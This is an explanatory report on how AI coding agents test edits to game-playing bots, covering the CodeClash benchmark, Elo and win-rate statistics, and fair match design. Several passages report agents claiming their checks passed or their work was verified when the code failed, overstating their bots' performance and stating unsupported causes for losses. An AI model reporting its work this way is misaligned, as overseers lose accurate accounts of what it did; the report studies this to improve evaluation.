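# Are simulated wins against earlier versions enough to validate an AI agent's changes to a competitive bot?

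## What counts as a validated change, and what a win is supposed to prove

A programming game is a contest between programs. The players write their code beforehand, and the code plays alone once a match starts. An early example is Core War, whose rules date from 1984, in which small assembly programs try to shut one another down inside a shared block of memory. Other games pit tanks, snakes or poker players against each other. People wrote the entries for most of the genre's history, but AI systems built on language models now write them too. In this report, the *bot* is the program that plays, and it makes no calls to a language model while playing. The *agent* is the AI system that writes the bot and revises it between matches. The *arena* is the game engine, including its rules, in which bots compete and receive scores.

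After editing its bot, an agent has to decide whether to keep the edit. One easy test is to play the new bot in the arena against a frozen copy from before the edit (the *previous version*) and count the wins. The agent can also play the new bot against *example opponents*, the ready-made and often weak bots that come with a game, or run it alone to see whether it now behaves as intended. How much these tests prove depends on what the agent wants to conclude from them, which often goes unstated.

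### Editing a bot in CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) is a benchmark that covers the whole cycle of editing a bot and testing it in competition. Two agents each start with a simple working bot and maintain it through a 15-round tournament. Each round begins with an edit phase, in which each agent works on its own code through a terminal for at most 30 turns, issuing a command and reading the output each turn. The agents have the game's documentation and everything they need to run the arena themselves. The two bots then play each other, usually 1,000 times because most of the benchmark's games involve chance, and the bot with more wins takes the round. Logs of these matches go into both agents' codebases before the next round.

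Those logs are the only new information an agent gets. It cannot see the opponent's code, and it remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote in its codebase. The main experiment covered eight language models and six games (BattleSnake, Core War, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble), for 25,200 rounds in all.

A round has no minimum winning margin, so a bot can win by 501 games to 499. Yang and colleagues chose this rule to avoid an arbitrary cutoff, and it is a reasonable way to award a point. But such a narrow win is almost no evidence that the winner is stronger, because two equal bots would finish at least that far apart by luck in almost every round.

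The official result doesn't test the edit either. Both agents revise their bots in the same phase, so a bot that won 480 games in one round and 530 in the next may have improved, or its opponent may have got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent can use the logs to tell whether the last round's changes raised its win rate, but that works only if the other agent left its bot unchanged. To test its own edit, an agent has to run its own games against a fixed opponent during the edit phase. The turn limit rarely prevents this, because one command can run many games, and GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models, typically stopped after about 15 of their 30 turns.

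### The rule for calling an edit tested

To find out how often agents ran such tests, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the transcripts of edit phases and answer a fixed list of questions. They removed the agents' stated reasoning first and left only commands and outputs, so that an agent's confident commentary could not sway the verdict. One question asks whether the agent validated its final edits to the bot by playing the game. A "yes" requires the following:

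- The arena ran a real game with the edited bot in it, and the agent checked who won.
- The opponent was a previous version, an example opponent or something similar. A game with only the new bot in it counts only where the change needs no opponent to check, such as a fix that stops a car from hitting the wall.
- Where there was an opponent, the new version "has to win (or have a good win rate)". A run that crashed, or in which the new version did clearly worse than the old one, does not count.
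- The version that played contained the core of the change. Minor edits afterwards are acceptable.

A separate question covers unit tests, which are small programs that check one piece of behaviour directly, such as whether the bot ever returns an illegal move. Unit tests and win rates from simulated games count as different kinds of check.

The best thing about this rule is that it requires a real game. *GameSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code for a live game they cannot run while they work, suggests that the substitutes are unreliable. The agents fell back on syntax checks, text searches and mock-ups built on their own assumptions about the game. Of the 617 attempts that did not solve the task, at least 191 ended with the agent reporting that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work. In 427 of the 617, the code failed inside the game, at loading or in the tests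 there, where no outside check could have caught the fault.

The CodeClash rule sets no minimum number of games or margin of victory, and it leaves the judge to decide what win rate is "good". A single win against the weakest example opponent satisfies it, and so does a thousand-game match against the previous version that ends 600 to 400. When the bot is tested against an example opponent, the rule doesn't require comparing its results with the old version's. A bot whose win rate against that opponent fell from 95% to 90% can therefore pass, as long as nobody measured the old version's win rate. Yang and colleagues wrote the rule to classify transcripts, and it is fine for that purpose, but it would be far too weak as a standard for accepting edits.

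### Win rate and Elo

The *win rate* of a bot is its share of games won, with a draw counting as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) / games

If a draw counts as half a win, a bot with 520 wins, 60 draws and 420 losses has a win rate of 55%. CodeClash also uses "win rate" for the share of whole tournaments, rather than individual games, that a model wins.

*Elo* is a rating scale, familiar from chess, on which the difference between two players predicts the win rate between them. If the new bot has rating R_new and the old one R_old, the predicted win rate of the new bot is

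P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_new − R_old)/400))

Solving for the rating difference gives 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points for a win rate p. A 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 points, because 0.55/0.45 is 1.22, whose logarithm is 0.087. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate adds about 7 Elo points. A 60% win rate corresponds to 70 points and 75% to about 191.

Only differences between ratings matter on this scale, since adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction. Yang and colleagues fix the average at 1200. They fit all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the observed tournament wins most probable, so the order of the results makes no difference. Because the ratings are fitted to tournament wins, a 46-point gap between two models predicts that the higher-rated one wins about 57% of their tournaments. It does not predict the share of individual games that one bot would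 win against the other.

### How often agents test their edits

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, validated its edits with simulations or unit tests in 56% of rounds, and GPT-5 did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each did so in about one round in five. The table lists these rates with the models' ratings across all six games.

| Model | Rounds with validated edits | Elo |
|---|---|---|
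| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 1389 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1360 |
| o3 | about 20% | 1343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 20% | 1125 |

GPT-5 judged its own transcripts as well as those of other models, so its labels needed a human check. Three members of the team independently labelled 100 transcripts, randomly sampled across models and games, yes or no for validation. Their majority verdict matched GPT-5's label in 94% of cases. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.845. This suggests that GPT-5 applied the rule much as people would, but it doesn't show whether the edits that passed were any good.

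The rates probably overstate slightly how often the agents validate their changes. A round without a significant edit counts as validated under both questions, and such rounds become more common late in a tournament. If a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rounds had no significant edit (an invented figure), it would have validated its changes in 46 of every 90 rounds that did, or 51%.

The two models that tested most are at the top of the table, but four models are too few to separate the effect of testing from everything else that differs between them. A model that writes better bots may simply also test more. Moreover, o3 tested about as rarely as Gemini 2.5 Pro but is rated 218 points higher, only 17 points below GPT-5. The 17-point gap is no larger than the uncertainty that Yang and colleagues attach to either rating.

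An experiment would be better evidence than this sort of comparison, and *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, 2026) comes close to one. Zhang retrained a fairly small open-weight model for the BattleSnake arena. One version learned from transcripts of stronger agents, with extra weight on those in which the agent checked its code after changing it. This version made fewer invalid submissions, but against the original model it won 3 rounds, lost 6 and tied 3, after Zhang excluded rounds with abnormal all-or-nothing scores. Another line of training used Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts, with the reasoning behind each step spelled out. The resulting model spent 11.3% of its actions on local testing, compared with 7.0% for Claude, yet its strongest version lost all 15 rounds to Claude. The numbers are small, and the training changed more than testing habits.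 Still, the results are consistent with the view that more checking mostly catches broken code and does little to help an agent identify which working edit is stronger.

The version of *CodeClash* published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers the original eight models, all from 2025. The best of them did not win a single round against an expert's bot. Agents have since become much better at the task. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 12 games from a programming competition at Tsinghua University, and bots written by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 finished first among the archived human entries in six of them.

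It is less clear whether testing has improved as much. The closest thing to an update is *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), which gave agents a game and an empty file, let them decide whether and how to test, and scored the finished programs on held-out games that the agents could not access. In a dungeon game, the agents ended 91 sessions themselves, and in 65 of those the final check included no new seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a game's random events). In Civilization, where one full game takes minutes to hours, the median number of fresh full-length tests of the exact program delivered was 1.5 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. These figures count tests of the finished program, whereas CodeClash counts rounds, so they can't show whether the rate has risen or fallen. They do show capable agents delivering bots on very little direct evidence. In 18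 of 21 cases, the agent's closing claim about its program's performance was higher than the held-out score.

Huang and Xiao also found that the amount of testing did not predict the score across combinations of model, effort setting and game. That agrees with the CodeClash table and with Zhang's result. The number of tests an agent runs is a poor guide to whether it knows its edit was good, and it is better to ask which claim a given test could support.

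### Three claims behind a good result

The narrowest claim is that *the edit does what the agent intended*, for example that the snake no longer turns into the wall, or that the tank fires where its target will be. A unit test or a run with only the new bot can often settle this in a few tries. Huang and Xiao describe an agent that tested a fix well in Civilization. Five settlers had each died the turn after they were built. The agent suspected enemy attacks and twice added escorts, to no effect. It then learned from a log that the game was disbanding the settlers for lack of food. The agent changed its rule for building them, replayed the same seed and saw a new settler survive. The diagnosis and the fix were both right, but the finished bot won only 2 of its 16 held-out games.

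A stronger claim is that *the new version beats the previous version*. If p(a, b) is the win rate that bot a would reach against bot b over an unlimited number of games, the claim is that p(new, old) > ½. A match between the two versions estimates p(new, old), with some sampling error. Because the whole bot plays, the match can expose an edit that works as intended but weakens the bot elsewhere by more than it helps. However, a win does not establish that the edit works as designed, because the new version may win through a side effect of the edit while the intended improvement does nothing.

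What the agent usually cares about is whether *the new version will do better against the field*, meaning the opponents the bot will actually meet, in the proportions in which it will meet them. If opponent k makes up a share q_k of the field, the expected win rate of a bot is

V(bot) = Σ q_k × p(bot, k)

and the claim is that V(new) > V(old). The quantity p(new, old), which is all that a match against the previous version measures, appears nowhere in this comparison unless copies of the old bot happen to be in the field. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption that strength against one opponent carries over to the rest, and results between bots can be non-transitive, with A beating B and B beating C while C beats A. In CodeClash the gap is especially awkward. The field in the coming round is a single bot, in a version that may not exist yet while the agent is testing.

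Yang, Liu and colleagues build the distinction into their benchmark. By default, an agent can use 128 units on small matches, at one unit per opponent, and these return detailed replays for working out what went wrong. It also gets 16 evaluations against all the archived bots, which number 44 to 323 depending on the game, and only these return a rating. In one run, an agent raised its bot for a resource game called *Dorado* from rank 41 to rank 2. Two of its other attempts, a larger team of heroes and the unconditional use of a special ability, put the bot at ranks 46 and 43. The agent went back to its best version before trying anything else.

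Under the CodeClash rule, evidence for any of these claims earns the same label. A solo run can count, and it tests whether the edit works. A match against the previous version counts, and it tests which of the two is stronger head to head. A win over an example opponent also counts, but it is evidence about the field only to the extent that the field resembles that opponent. These claims require different opponents, numbers of games and precautions, which the rest of the report covers.

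## Choosing the check: a solo run, an example opponent or the previous version

The easiest of these claims to test is that the edit does what the agent intended, because the agent can often test it without an opponent. Testing a claim about strength requires an opponent, and the choice between an example opponent and the previous version affects both what a win means and how many games it takes to detect an improvement.

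### Solo runs

Many crashes, illegal moves, timeouts and wall collisions happen whatever the opponent does, so running the new bot alone will usually expose them. These faults can decide a tournament. Zhang looked at why bots failed when Qwen3 Coder 30B, the open-weight model in the BattleSnake training experiments, competed against itself. A BattleSnake bot is a small web server that receives the state of the board from the arena and sends back a move. Most often, the agent had deleted the lines that start the server, either by overwriting the whole file or by cutting off everything after a certain line. The next most common fault was broken code, such as a `return` statement outside any function or a damaged definition of the function that picks the move. Some rewritten files compiled but sent replies that the arena could not read.

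Such failures were common, although Zhang gives conflicting figures. In one passage, Zhang reports valid submissions in roughly 40% of the rounds Qwen3 played against itself, but another passage gives roughly 40% as the share with invalid submissions. Models trained on stronger agents' transcripts broke their bots in similar ways.

These faults can also corrupt a later match. When both bots failed, the arena scored the round as 1,000 ties, which gives the same 50% win rate as two evenly matched bots. If only the old version fails to start, the new one can win every game without being any better. An agent that reads only the win rate could miss both problems, so it should run each version alone before playing them against each other.

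Zhang recommends compiling the file before submission and confirming that the startup lines are still there. Compiling catches the misplaced `return`, but a file with no startup lines still compiles, as did the files that sent unreadable replies. Starting the bot and requesting a move is safer because it catches all of these faults, and it takes little longer.

Chess programmers have a stricter solo check called *perft*. The program counts every sequence of legal moves to a fixed depth from a given position, and the programmer compares the total with a published figure. From the opening position there are 20 sequences at depth one, 400 at depth two and 8,902 at depth three. An error in how the program handles a rule such as castling will usually make the count wrong at some depth.

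Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had coding agents write 34 chess engines (programs that play chess) in 17 main programming languages. For 26 of them, the agents built a perft test, which checks move generation, without being explicitly told to. In one session, nearly half of the user's prompts were for repairing move-generation faults that perft kept exposing. But the engines with a perft test ranged from about 520 to about 2,100 Elo, so legal play, though necessary, is very weak evidence of strength.

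The same limit applies to more sophisticated solo checks. The Civilization agent's fix for its vanishing settlers worked in a replay, but the finished bot won only 2 of 16 held-out games. Huang and Xiao compare this with a StarCraft II case in which an agent noticed that one of its wins had used 46,824 of the 48,000 time steps allowed. It reran the game with extra logging and found that its attacking army was wandering because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent added a systematic search of the map and won the rerun in 67% fewer steps. The finished bot won 14 of 16 held-out games.

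Both agents found a real fault and confirmed that their fix worked, so the quality of the check does not explain the gap between 2 wins and 14. A bot that keeps its settlers alive can still lose for many other reasons, which a replay that checks only the settlers does not test.

A solo run can also reward the wrong behaviour. A snake alone on the board may survive a long time by circling in open space, but the same habit can get it trapped against another snake.

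### Example opponents

A game against an example opponent tests the whole bot, including its reactions to another player, and is a good way to catch major faults. If the old version beat a simple example bot in 95% of games, an equally good new version would win about 38 out of 40. If the new version wins only 28, something has gone badly wrong, and 40 games are enough to show it.

An example opponent also stays the same from one edit to the next, whereas the previous version changes whenever the agent accepts an edit. The agent can therefore compare results from different days, as long as the settings and hardware also stay the same. On Acher and Jézéquel's hardware, the chess engine Stockfish played at about 2,050 Elo when set to 2,400. An agent can still use that setting to compare two versions of its bot, but it will greatly overestimate the bot's absolute strength if it assumes the opponent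 plays at 2,400. Agents wrote their own rating scripts for 15 engines and overestimated 11 of them by 200 to 1,100 points. Acher and Jézéquel attribute this to the mislabelled settings, too few games and very short thinking times.

The main problem with example opponents is that a decent bot soon beats them nearly every time, which makes further improvements very hard to measure. Suppose a bot improves by 35 Elo points. Against an opponent of equal strength, its win rate rises from 50% to 55%, or five extra wins per 100 games. Against an opponent it already beats 95% of the time, the same improvement raises its win rate to about 95.9%, or less than one extra win per 100 games.

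The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, puts a figure on this. If games are independent and none are drawn, the standard error of a win rate p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert it into Elo points, divide by the slope of the Elo curve, which is the amount the win rate changes per point:

slope = (ln 10 / 400) × p(1 − p)

The result is the formula that Acher and Jézéquel use:

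standard error in Elo ≈ 400 / (ln 10 × √(n × p(1 − p)))

This comes to about 347/√n at a win rate of 50% and about 797/√n at 95%. The last column of the table gives the number of games needed to match the precision of one game at 50%.

| Win rate against the opponent | Standard error in Elo | After 400 games | Games for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 347/√n | 17 | 1 |
| 75% | 401/√n | 20 | 1.3 |
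| 90% | 579/√n | 29 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 797/√n | 40 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1,746/√n | 87 | 25 |

A moderately weak opponent is therefore not much of a problem. The number of games needed rises steeply only when the bot's win rate exceeds about 90%. The formula is symmetrical, so a bot that loses 95% of its games against the opponent needs as many games as one that wins 95%.

These figures are for one bot's rating relative to one opponent. To compare two versions through an example opponent, an agent has to measure both, and each measurement has its own error. If it splits n games evenly between the versions, each rating has a standard error √2 times as large as n games would give, and taking the difference multiplies the error by √2 again. The comparison therefore has twice the standard error of a direct match of n games between the versions, so it needs four times as many games to be equally precise,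 even when the example opponent is ideally matched. At a 95% win rate, it needs about 21 times as many. An agent that already has a large, reliable set of games for the old version can avoid many of the extra games, but not those needed because of the lopsided scores.

If the bot wins or loses every game, the formula can't produce a rating, and the games give only a bound on it. This happened to about a dozen of Acher and Jézéquel's engines when they played five reference opponents. To rate them, Acher and Jézéquel also had the engines play one another, which gave them opponents closer to their own strength. Two of the agents had already had the same problem with Stockfish and turned to an opponent that picks legal moves at random, so that a very weak engine could win some games.

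If the opponent's strength is adjustable, the agent should look for a setting where its bot wins about half the time. One of Acher and Jézéquel's agents did this well. It played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three settings (1,320, 1,500 and 1,700) and centred its estimate on the setting where it scored closest to 50%. Its estimate of 1,500 was within a point of the external measurement of 1,499, but that measurement had a margin of 171 points either way, and a later fit to more games put the engine nearer 1,315.

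StarCraft II's built-in opponents offer a similar choice. In Huang and Xiao's tests, bots written by Fable 5 won every game at the "Harder" level, 64% at "Very Hard" and none at the top level. A small improvement could show up clearly only at "Very Hard". But many programming games come with a single simple bot. Once the agent's bot beats it almost every time, that opponent is useful mainly for catching changes that make the agent's bot much worse.

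### The previous version

The previous version is nearly always a well-matched opponent, with a win rate near 50%, because most edits change a bot's strength only a little. The agent needs just one match, and the result is direct evidence of which version is stronger head to head. The match needs no outside code, only a saved copy of the bot. In the forum thread *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, chess programmer JoAnn Peeler recommends playing the previous version to find out whether a feature helps or hurts, and a varied group of other engines to estimate by how much.

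The drawback is that the two versions share most of their code, and therefore most of their behavior. A shared fault handicaps both equally, so it doesn't change the win rate. If both snakes handle the same kind of corner badly, thousands of games between them can fail to show that the corner matters.

CRoberson's *Issue with self play testing* describes a subtler version of this problem with the chess engine Ares. An edit made Ares take more account of a certain type of attack on the king, both when attacking and when defending. The new version beat the old one by 28 Elo points, and in those games it made attacks that the old version had not taken into account. But the old version never made such attacks itself, so the games didn't test the new version's improved defence. CRoberson guessed that the full gain might be twice as large.

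That guess could easily be wrong, since the 28 points may be inflated. Evert, another engine programmer, pointed out in the same thread that other opponents may already be able to counter the attack, so the new version would gain less against them. Still, half of the edit clearly went untested. Before relying on a match against the previous version, an agent should check whether that version ever creates the situation the edit is meant to handle. If it doesn't, the agent needs an opponent that does, and it can write a crude one.

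Evert's rule of thumb is that self-testing works fairly well for adjusting the weights of features an engine already has, but that you need other opponents to find its weaknesses. This seems right to me only as a guide to choosing a check, because changing weights alters how often familiar situations arise, while a new feature may concern situations that neither version produces.

### Why a win does not confirm the reason for the edit

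An agent usually makes an edit because it has a theory about why the bot was losing. A match doesn't test that theory, so a win by the new version doesn't show that the theory was right, and agents' theories are often poorly supported.

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents in CodeClash gave unsupported explanations for their losses. An explanation counted if the agent stated it as a specific fact, had the means to check it, and had seen nothing from which it could reasonably draw that conclusion. For example, an agent might say its robot lost by hitting a wall when it has seen only that the robot lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such claims in about 17% of rounds overall and 46% of rounds in BattleSnake. In a typical case, an agent read the opening lines of a single game log, stopping well before the decisive moment, and then stated why it had lost.

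GPT-5 did the labelling again, and its verdict matched the majority of three human annotators in 88% of 100 transcripts. When they disagreed, GPT-5 was slightly more likely than the annotators to flag a claim as unsupported. The true rates may therefore be a little lower than reported, although Yang and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that their rates are conservative. An unsupported explanation can also turn out to be correct. Even so, an agent that guesses at the cause of its losses in nearly half of rounds shouldn't treat a later win as confirmation that it guessed correctly.

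The explanations that agents do test also often fail. Huang and Xiao looked for episodes in which an agent observed something, proposed an explanation and ran a test that could distinguish that explanation from the alternatives. In about a quarter of these episodes, the agent revised or rejected its explanation, as the Civilization agent did.

If an agent only has to decide whether to keep an edit, and its match was fair and long enough, it can keep the edit without knowing why it works. Evert describes the development of Stockfish, an extremely strong engine, as roughly a matter of adding many terms to the program and keeping those that help. But a false diagnosis in the agent's notes can misdirect its edits in later rounds. The reason an edit works also affects whether the gain is likely to carry over to opponents that play differently.

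Suppose an agent decides that its snake has been starving. It adds a rule that sends the snake towards food when its health is low, and also rewrites the code that chooses between safe moves. The new version beats the old one in 58% of games (all figures in this example are invented). A unit test can put a hungry snake two squares from food and check that it moves towards the food. If the test passes, the rule works, but the wins may have come from the other change.

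To find that out, the agent can put the food rule behind a switch, turn it off, leave the rest of the edit in place and play the old version again. If the bot still wins about 58% of games, the rewrite caused the improvement. If its win rate falls back to about 50%, the food rule was responsible, at least in combination with the rewrite. The agent will need enough games to distinguish these results. The switch helps only when an edit contains more than one change, because turning off the only change would restore the old version.

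Even then, the starvation theory may be wrong. Eating makes a snake longer, and in BattleSnake the longer snake wins a head-on collision, so the food rule could be winning games that way instead. Turning off the rule removes both effects. To separate them, the agent has to check the logs and count how often the old version lost by starving. If it starved in only 3 of every 100 games, preventing starvation can add at most about 3 percentage points to the win rate, and the other 5 must have another cause.

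One edit in the *Dorado* run reported by Yang, Liu and colleagues mixed two changes in this way. It stopped the bot from counting dead heroes as occupying a mine, and it raised the penalty for sending a hero to an occupied mine from 600 to 2,000. The bot's best rank improved from 35 to 29, but that result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The next recorded improvement raised the penalty again, to 5,000, and took the bot to rank 18, which suggests that the penalty mattered a good deal. Testing a version with the corrected count and the old penalty would have shown the effect of the correction alone.

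### Matching the check to the edit

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Testing* page also recommends different checks for different kinds of edit, with perft for new move-generation code, and test positions and matches for changes to how an engine searches and evaluates positions. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a quick check for edits that should leave behaviour unchanged. The `bench` command reports how many positions the engine examined on a standard workload. If a supposedly harmless clean-up alters that number, the engine's behaviour has changed. An identical number is good evidence, though not proof, that it hasn't.

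The table applies the same idea to bots in general, using the kinds of edit that Yang and colleagues distinguish in CodeClash. In CodeClash tournaments, large additions dominate the early rounds, and small fixes and adjustments become more common later. Solo runs should therefore make up a smaller share of the checks in later rounds, because they reveal almost nothing about a small adjustment to a number.

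| Edit | Check of the behaviour itself | Games against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up meant to change nothing | Same moves as before on saved positions; time per move no worse | None if the moves and timing match |
| Fix for a crash, illegal move, timeout or wall collision | Solo run or unit test that reproduces the old fault | Short match against the previous version, to catch damage elsewhere |
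| Fix for a fault that depends on the opponent, such as missed shots | Unit test, or a replay of the game in which the fault appeared | Match against the previous version, if its play brings out the fault; otherwise an opponent that does |
| Adjustment of a number, such as a penalty or threshold | Confirmation that the bot uses the new value | Long match against the previous version |
| New feature | Unit test, plus a log of how often the feature acts in real games | Match against the previous version; a second with the feature off if the edit contains other changes |
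| Rewrite of the bot's main logic | Solo run from startup to the end of a game | Example opponent for gross faults, then a match against the previous version |

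## Setting up a fair match between two versions

An edit to a working bot often raises its win rate by only a few percentage points, and a careless set-up can easily produce a difference that large by itself. The steps below are in the order an agent would take them.

### Freeze both versions

The agent should copy each version into its own folder and leave both folders unchanged until the match ends. If it edits either folder during the match, the later games test a different bot. Yang, Liu and colleagues prevent this in the Tsinghua benchmark by running every match on immutable snapshots.

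The agent also has to confirm that the file it submits is the one it tested, since agents sometimes edit the file after the last test. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any byte does. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) kept a cryptographic identifier with the frozen model that predicts winners in their card-game experiments. An agent can likewise keep a hash of the bot it tested and compare it with the hash of the file it submits.

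A matching hash doesn't prove that the arena ran that code. If an agent edits the Java source of a RoboCode bot, for example, and forgets to recompile it, the old bot plays itself and scores about 50%, regardless of whether the edit helped. A fingerprint of the bot's behaviour catches this. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for chess programmers, uses the `bench` count as this fingerprint and has the programmer enter it for both engines when creating a test. A bot for another game could play a few saved positions and print a hash of its moves.

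### Give both the same time and processor load

Both versions need the same time limit, memory and number of threads. Fishtest, which tests changes to Stockfish on volunteers' computers, sets all of these explicitly. The sample command in Stockfish's *Running Fastchess* gives each engine one second per game plus a hundredth of a second per move, one thread, and 16 megabytes of memory for stored positions.

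Equal limits don't help much on an overloaded machine. In the forum thread *Time forfeits because of too few cores?*, Szots reports running three engine tournaments at once on a four-core computer and seeing many more losses on time than fellow testers did. Szots suspected that a logic game running on the fourth core was the cause. Some engines seemed more sensitive than others, and this can bias a test. If the edit makes the bot think for longer, an overloaded machine will penalise the new version more than the old one. Running fewer games at once is the obvious remedy, especially in games where both bots compute at the same time.

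Another option is to limit computation instead of time, for example by letting each version examine the same number of positions per move. Processor load then no longer affects the results, but neither does any slowdown caused by an edit, so the agent still needs some games at the real time limit.

### Swap seats and reuse the map

A bot's *seat* is its position in the game, such as first mover, White or a particular starting corner. Some seats are better than others. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a champion program play itself 557,056 times. The first of the four seats won 26.19% of games and the last won 22.45%, each give or take 0.11 percentage points.

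Fixed seats can put bots in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues ranked the top four programs from a mahjong competition by playing each deal in all 24 possible seatings. The third-placed program averaged −0.42 points a game and the fourth −0.63. With fixed seats and a new deal each game, they swapped places, with the third-placed program averaging −1.71 and the fourth −1.57.

Suppose that, in a two-player game, the first seat wins 70% of games between equal bots. If the new version always plays from that seat, it will win about 70 of 100 games even if the edit had no effect, and playing more games will only make this misleading result look more certain.

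Yang and colleagues tested whether seat order affects results in CodeClash by running two unedited starter bots in a fixed order for 25 rounds. Only Battlecode 2025, a strategy game from MIT, showed a seat advantage. They now shuffle the order in every arena, which brought the Battlecode win rate back to 50%. The shuffle happens only in the official competition phase, so an agent that calls the game engine directly has to swap the seats itself.

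Shuffling the seats removes the bias, but giving each version both seats equally often also reduces the variance. The table shows this for two games between equal bots when the bot in the first seat wins 70% of games overall. The number of games needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance.

| How the two games are set up | New version's expected win rate | Variance of its number of wins |
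|---|---|---|
| Both from the first seat | 70% | 0.42 |
| Seats drawn at random | 50% | 0.50 |
| One from each seat, on different maps | 50% | 0.42 |
| One from each seat, on the same map | 50% | 0.42 or less |

With random seats, each version has a 50% chance of winning each game, so the variance in wins over two games is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. With one game from each seat, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is 16% lower.

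Using the same map or seed for both games reduces the variance more when the seat advantage differs from map to map. If the first seat wins with probability p on a given map, the pair has variance 2p(1 − p), and Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, show that the overall variance is the average of this value over maps. Suppose the first seat wins 90% of games on half the maps and 50% on the rest. The average is still 70%, but the variance of a pair falls to 0.34 because the two versions usually win one game each on the lopsided maps.

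Goodman and colleagues estimated the saving for 11 tabletop games. It was zero in Dots and Boxes, 18% in Sushi Go and 55% in poker. They regard these figures as upper bounds. The poker games were also very short, often a single hand, so the cards decided most of them. In most games, the seed mattered more as the players became more skilled, so pairing should become more useful as a bot improves.

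Poker programmers have long used the same method. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes how the Annual Computer Poker Competition dealt each hand twice so that both programs played both sets of cards.

Pairing works only if the game's random events use a separate seed from the bots. If the bots and the game draw from the same sequence of random numbers, an edited bot that draws one extra number changes every later shuffle, and the two games no longer match.

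In games with more than two seats, the new version can play several copies of the old one and rotate through every seat. Xu (2026), in *Text Is the Bottleneck*, tested mahjong bots this way against three copies of one opponent, using 25 seeds with four rotations each for a total of 100 games per test. If the arena doesn't let the agent set the seed, the agent can still split the seats evenly. *AutoHarness* (2026) split them evenly over 40 matches per two-player game, with random seeds.

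### Score each pair as one result

Two games played on the same map are not independent, so testers treat the pair as a single measurement, which halves the number of data points, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out. In chess, the new version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points in a pair. Fishtest uses the *pentanomial model*, which counts these five results instead of individual wins, draws and losses.

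The calculation is simple. If m pairs give an average of x̄ points with standard deviation s, then

win rate = x̄ / 2

standard error of the win rate = s / (2√m)

The table applies this to two published tests, the worked example in *Proper Engine Testing* and a Stockfish change from February 2025 recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025).

| Test | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 | Variance of a pair | Variance if games were independent |
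|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proper Engine Testing* | 130 | 455 | 782 | 570 | 156 | 0.258 | 0.265 |
| Next Chess Move | 499 | 14,963 | 37,431 | 14,978 | 545 | 0.125 | 0.260 |

The choice of method hardly matters in the guide's example. But in the Stockfish test, treating the games as independent would make the standard error 1.44 times too large and roughly double the number of games the test seems to need.

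The source of the correlation is not entirely clear. Michel (2019) found in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* that pairing cut the variance by about 15% on Fishtest at the time, and asked whether this was because some openings favour one colour or because closely related engines tend to play similar games. Another tester, Kai Laskos, found a 12% reduction both between successive versions of Stockfish and between distant ones, which suggests that the openings are the cause. However, Laskos still saw a 9% reduction with openings that Stockfish evaluated as almost perfectly balanced, though its evaluations are only a rough guide. Fishtest's sample command now uses a book of deliberately unbalanced openings, which probably explains much of the larger reduction in the 2025 test.

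Assuming independence can also make the error look too small. Suppose an edit makes a bot more aggressive, so it wins from both seats on small maps and loses from both on large ones. With equal numbers of small and large maps, every pair scores 0 or 2 and the variance is 1, twice what it would be if the games were independent. An agent that assumed independence would then be overconfident. Calculating the error from pair scores gives the right value in both cases, provided the maps are a fair sample of those the bot will meet.

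### Vary the starting positions

A deterministic bot always makes the same move in the same situation. If two such bots play on a fixed map with no random events, they play the same game every time, so a thousand games give no more information than one. A fixed set of maps has the same problem. Suppose an agent plays each of ten maps 50 times from each seat, and the score is 600–400. This may be a 12–8 result from 20 distinct games, each repeated 50 times. The standard error would then be about 11 percentage points, but the agent would calculate 1.5 if it treated all 1,000 games as independent.

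Yang and colleagues found that Battlecode was the only deterministic arena they examined. If the map was also fixed, their 25-round seat check in Battlecode repeated the same game 25 times. It would then show which seat wins that game, but not how large the seat advantage is in general.

The solution is to give each pair of games a different starting point. Fishtest draws openings in random order from a large file and plays each one twice, with the colours reversed for the second game. In other games, the agent can change the map or the seed, or begin with a few random legal moves. A bot that makes random choices should also get its own new seed for each game.

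To check that the starts vary, the agent can hash each game's move list and count the distinct hashes. This catches only exact copies. Small timing differences can make a bot choose a different move late in an otherwise identical game, and that game counts as distinct even though it adds very little new evidence.

Determinism can reduce noise when the starts vary. If an edit doesn't affect play on a map, the two versions play the same game from both seats and split the pair evenly, so that map adds no noise. Michel suggested using this in chess by having closely related engines search a fixed number of positions. The score would move closer to 50%, but the noise might shrink by more. Michel had not yet tried it on Fishtest.

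### Fix the scoring rules and save every game

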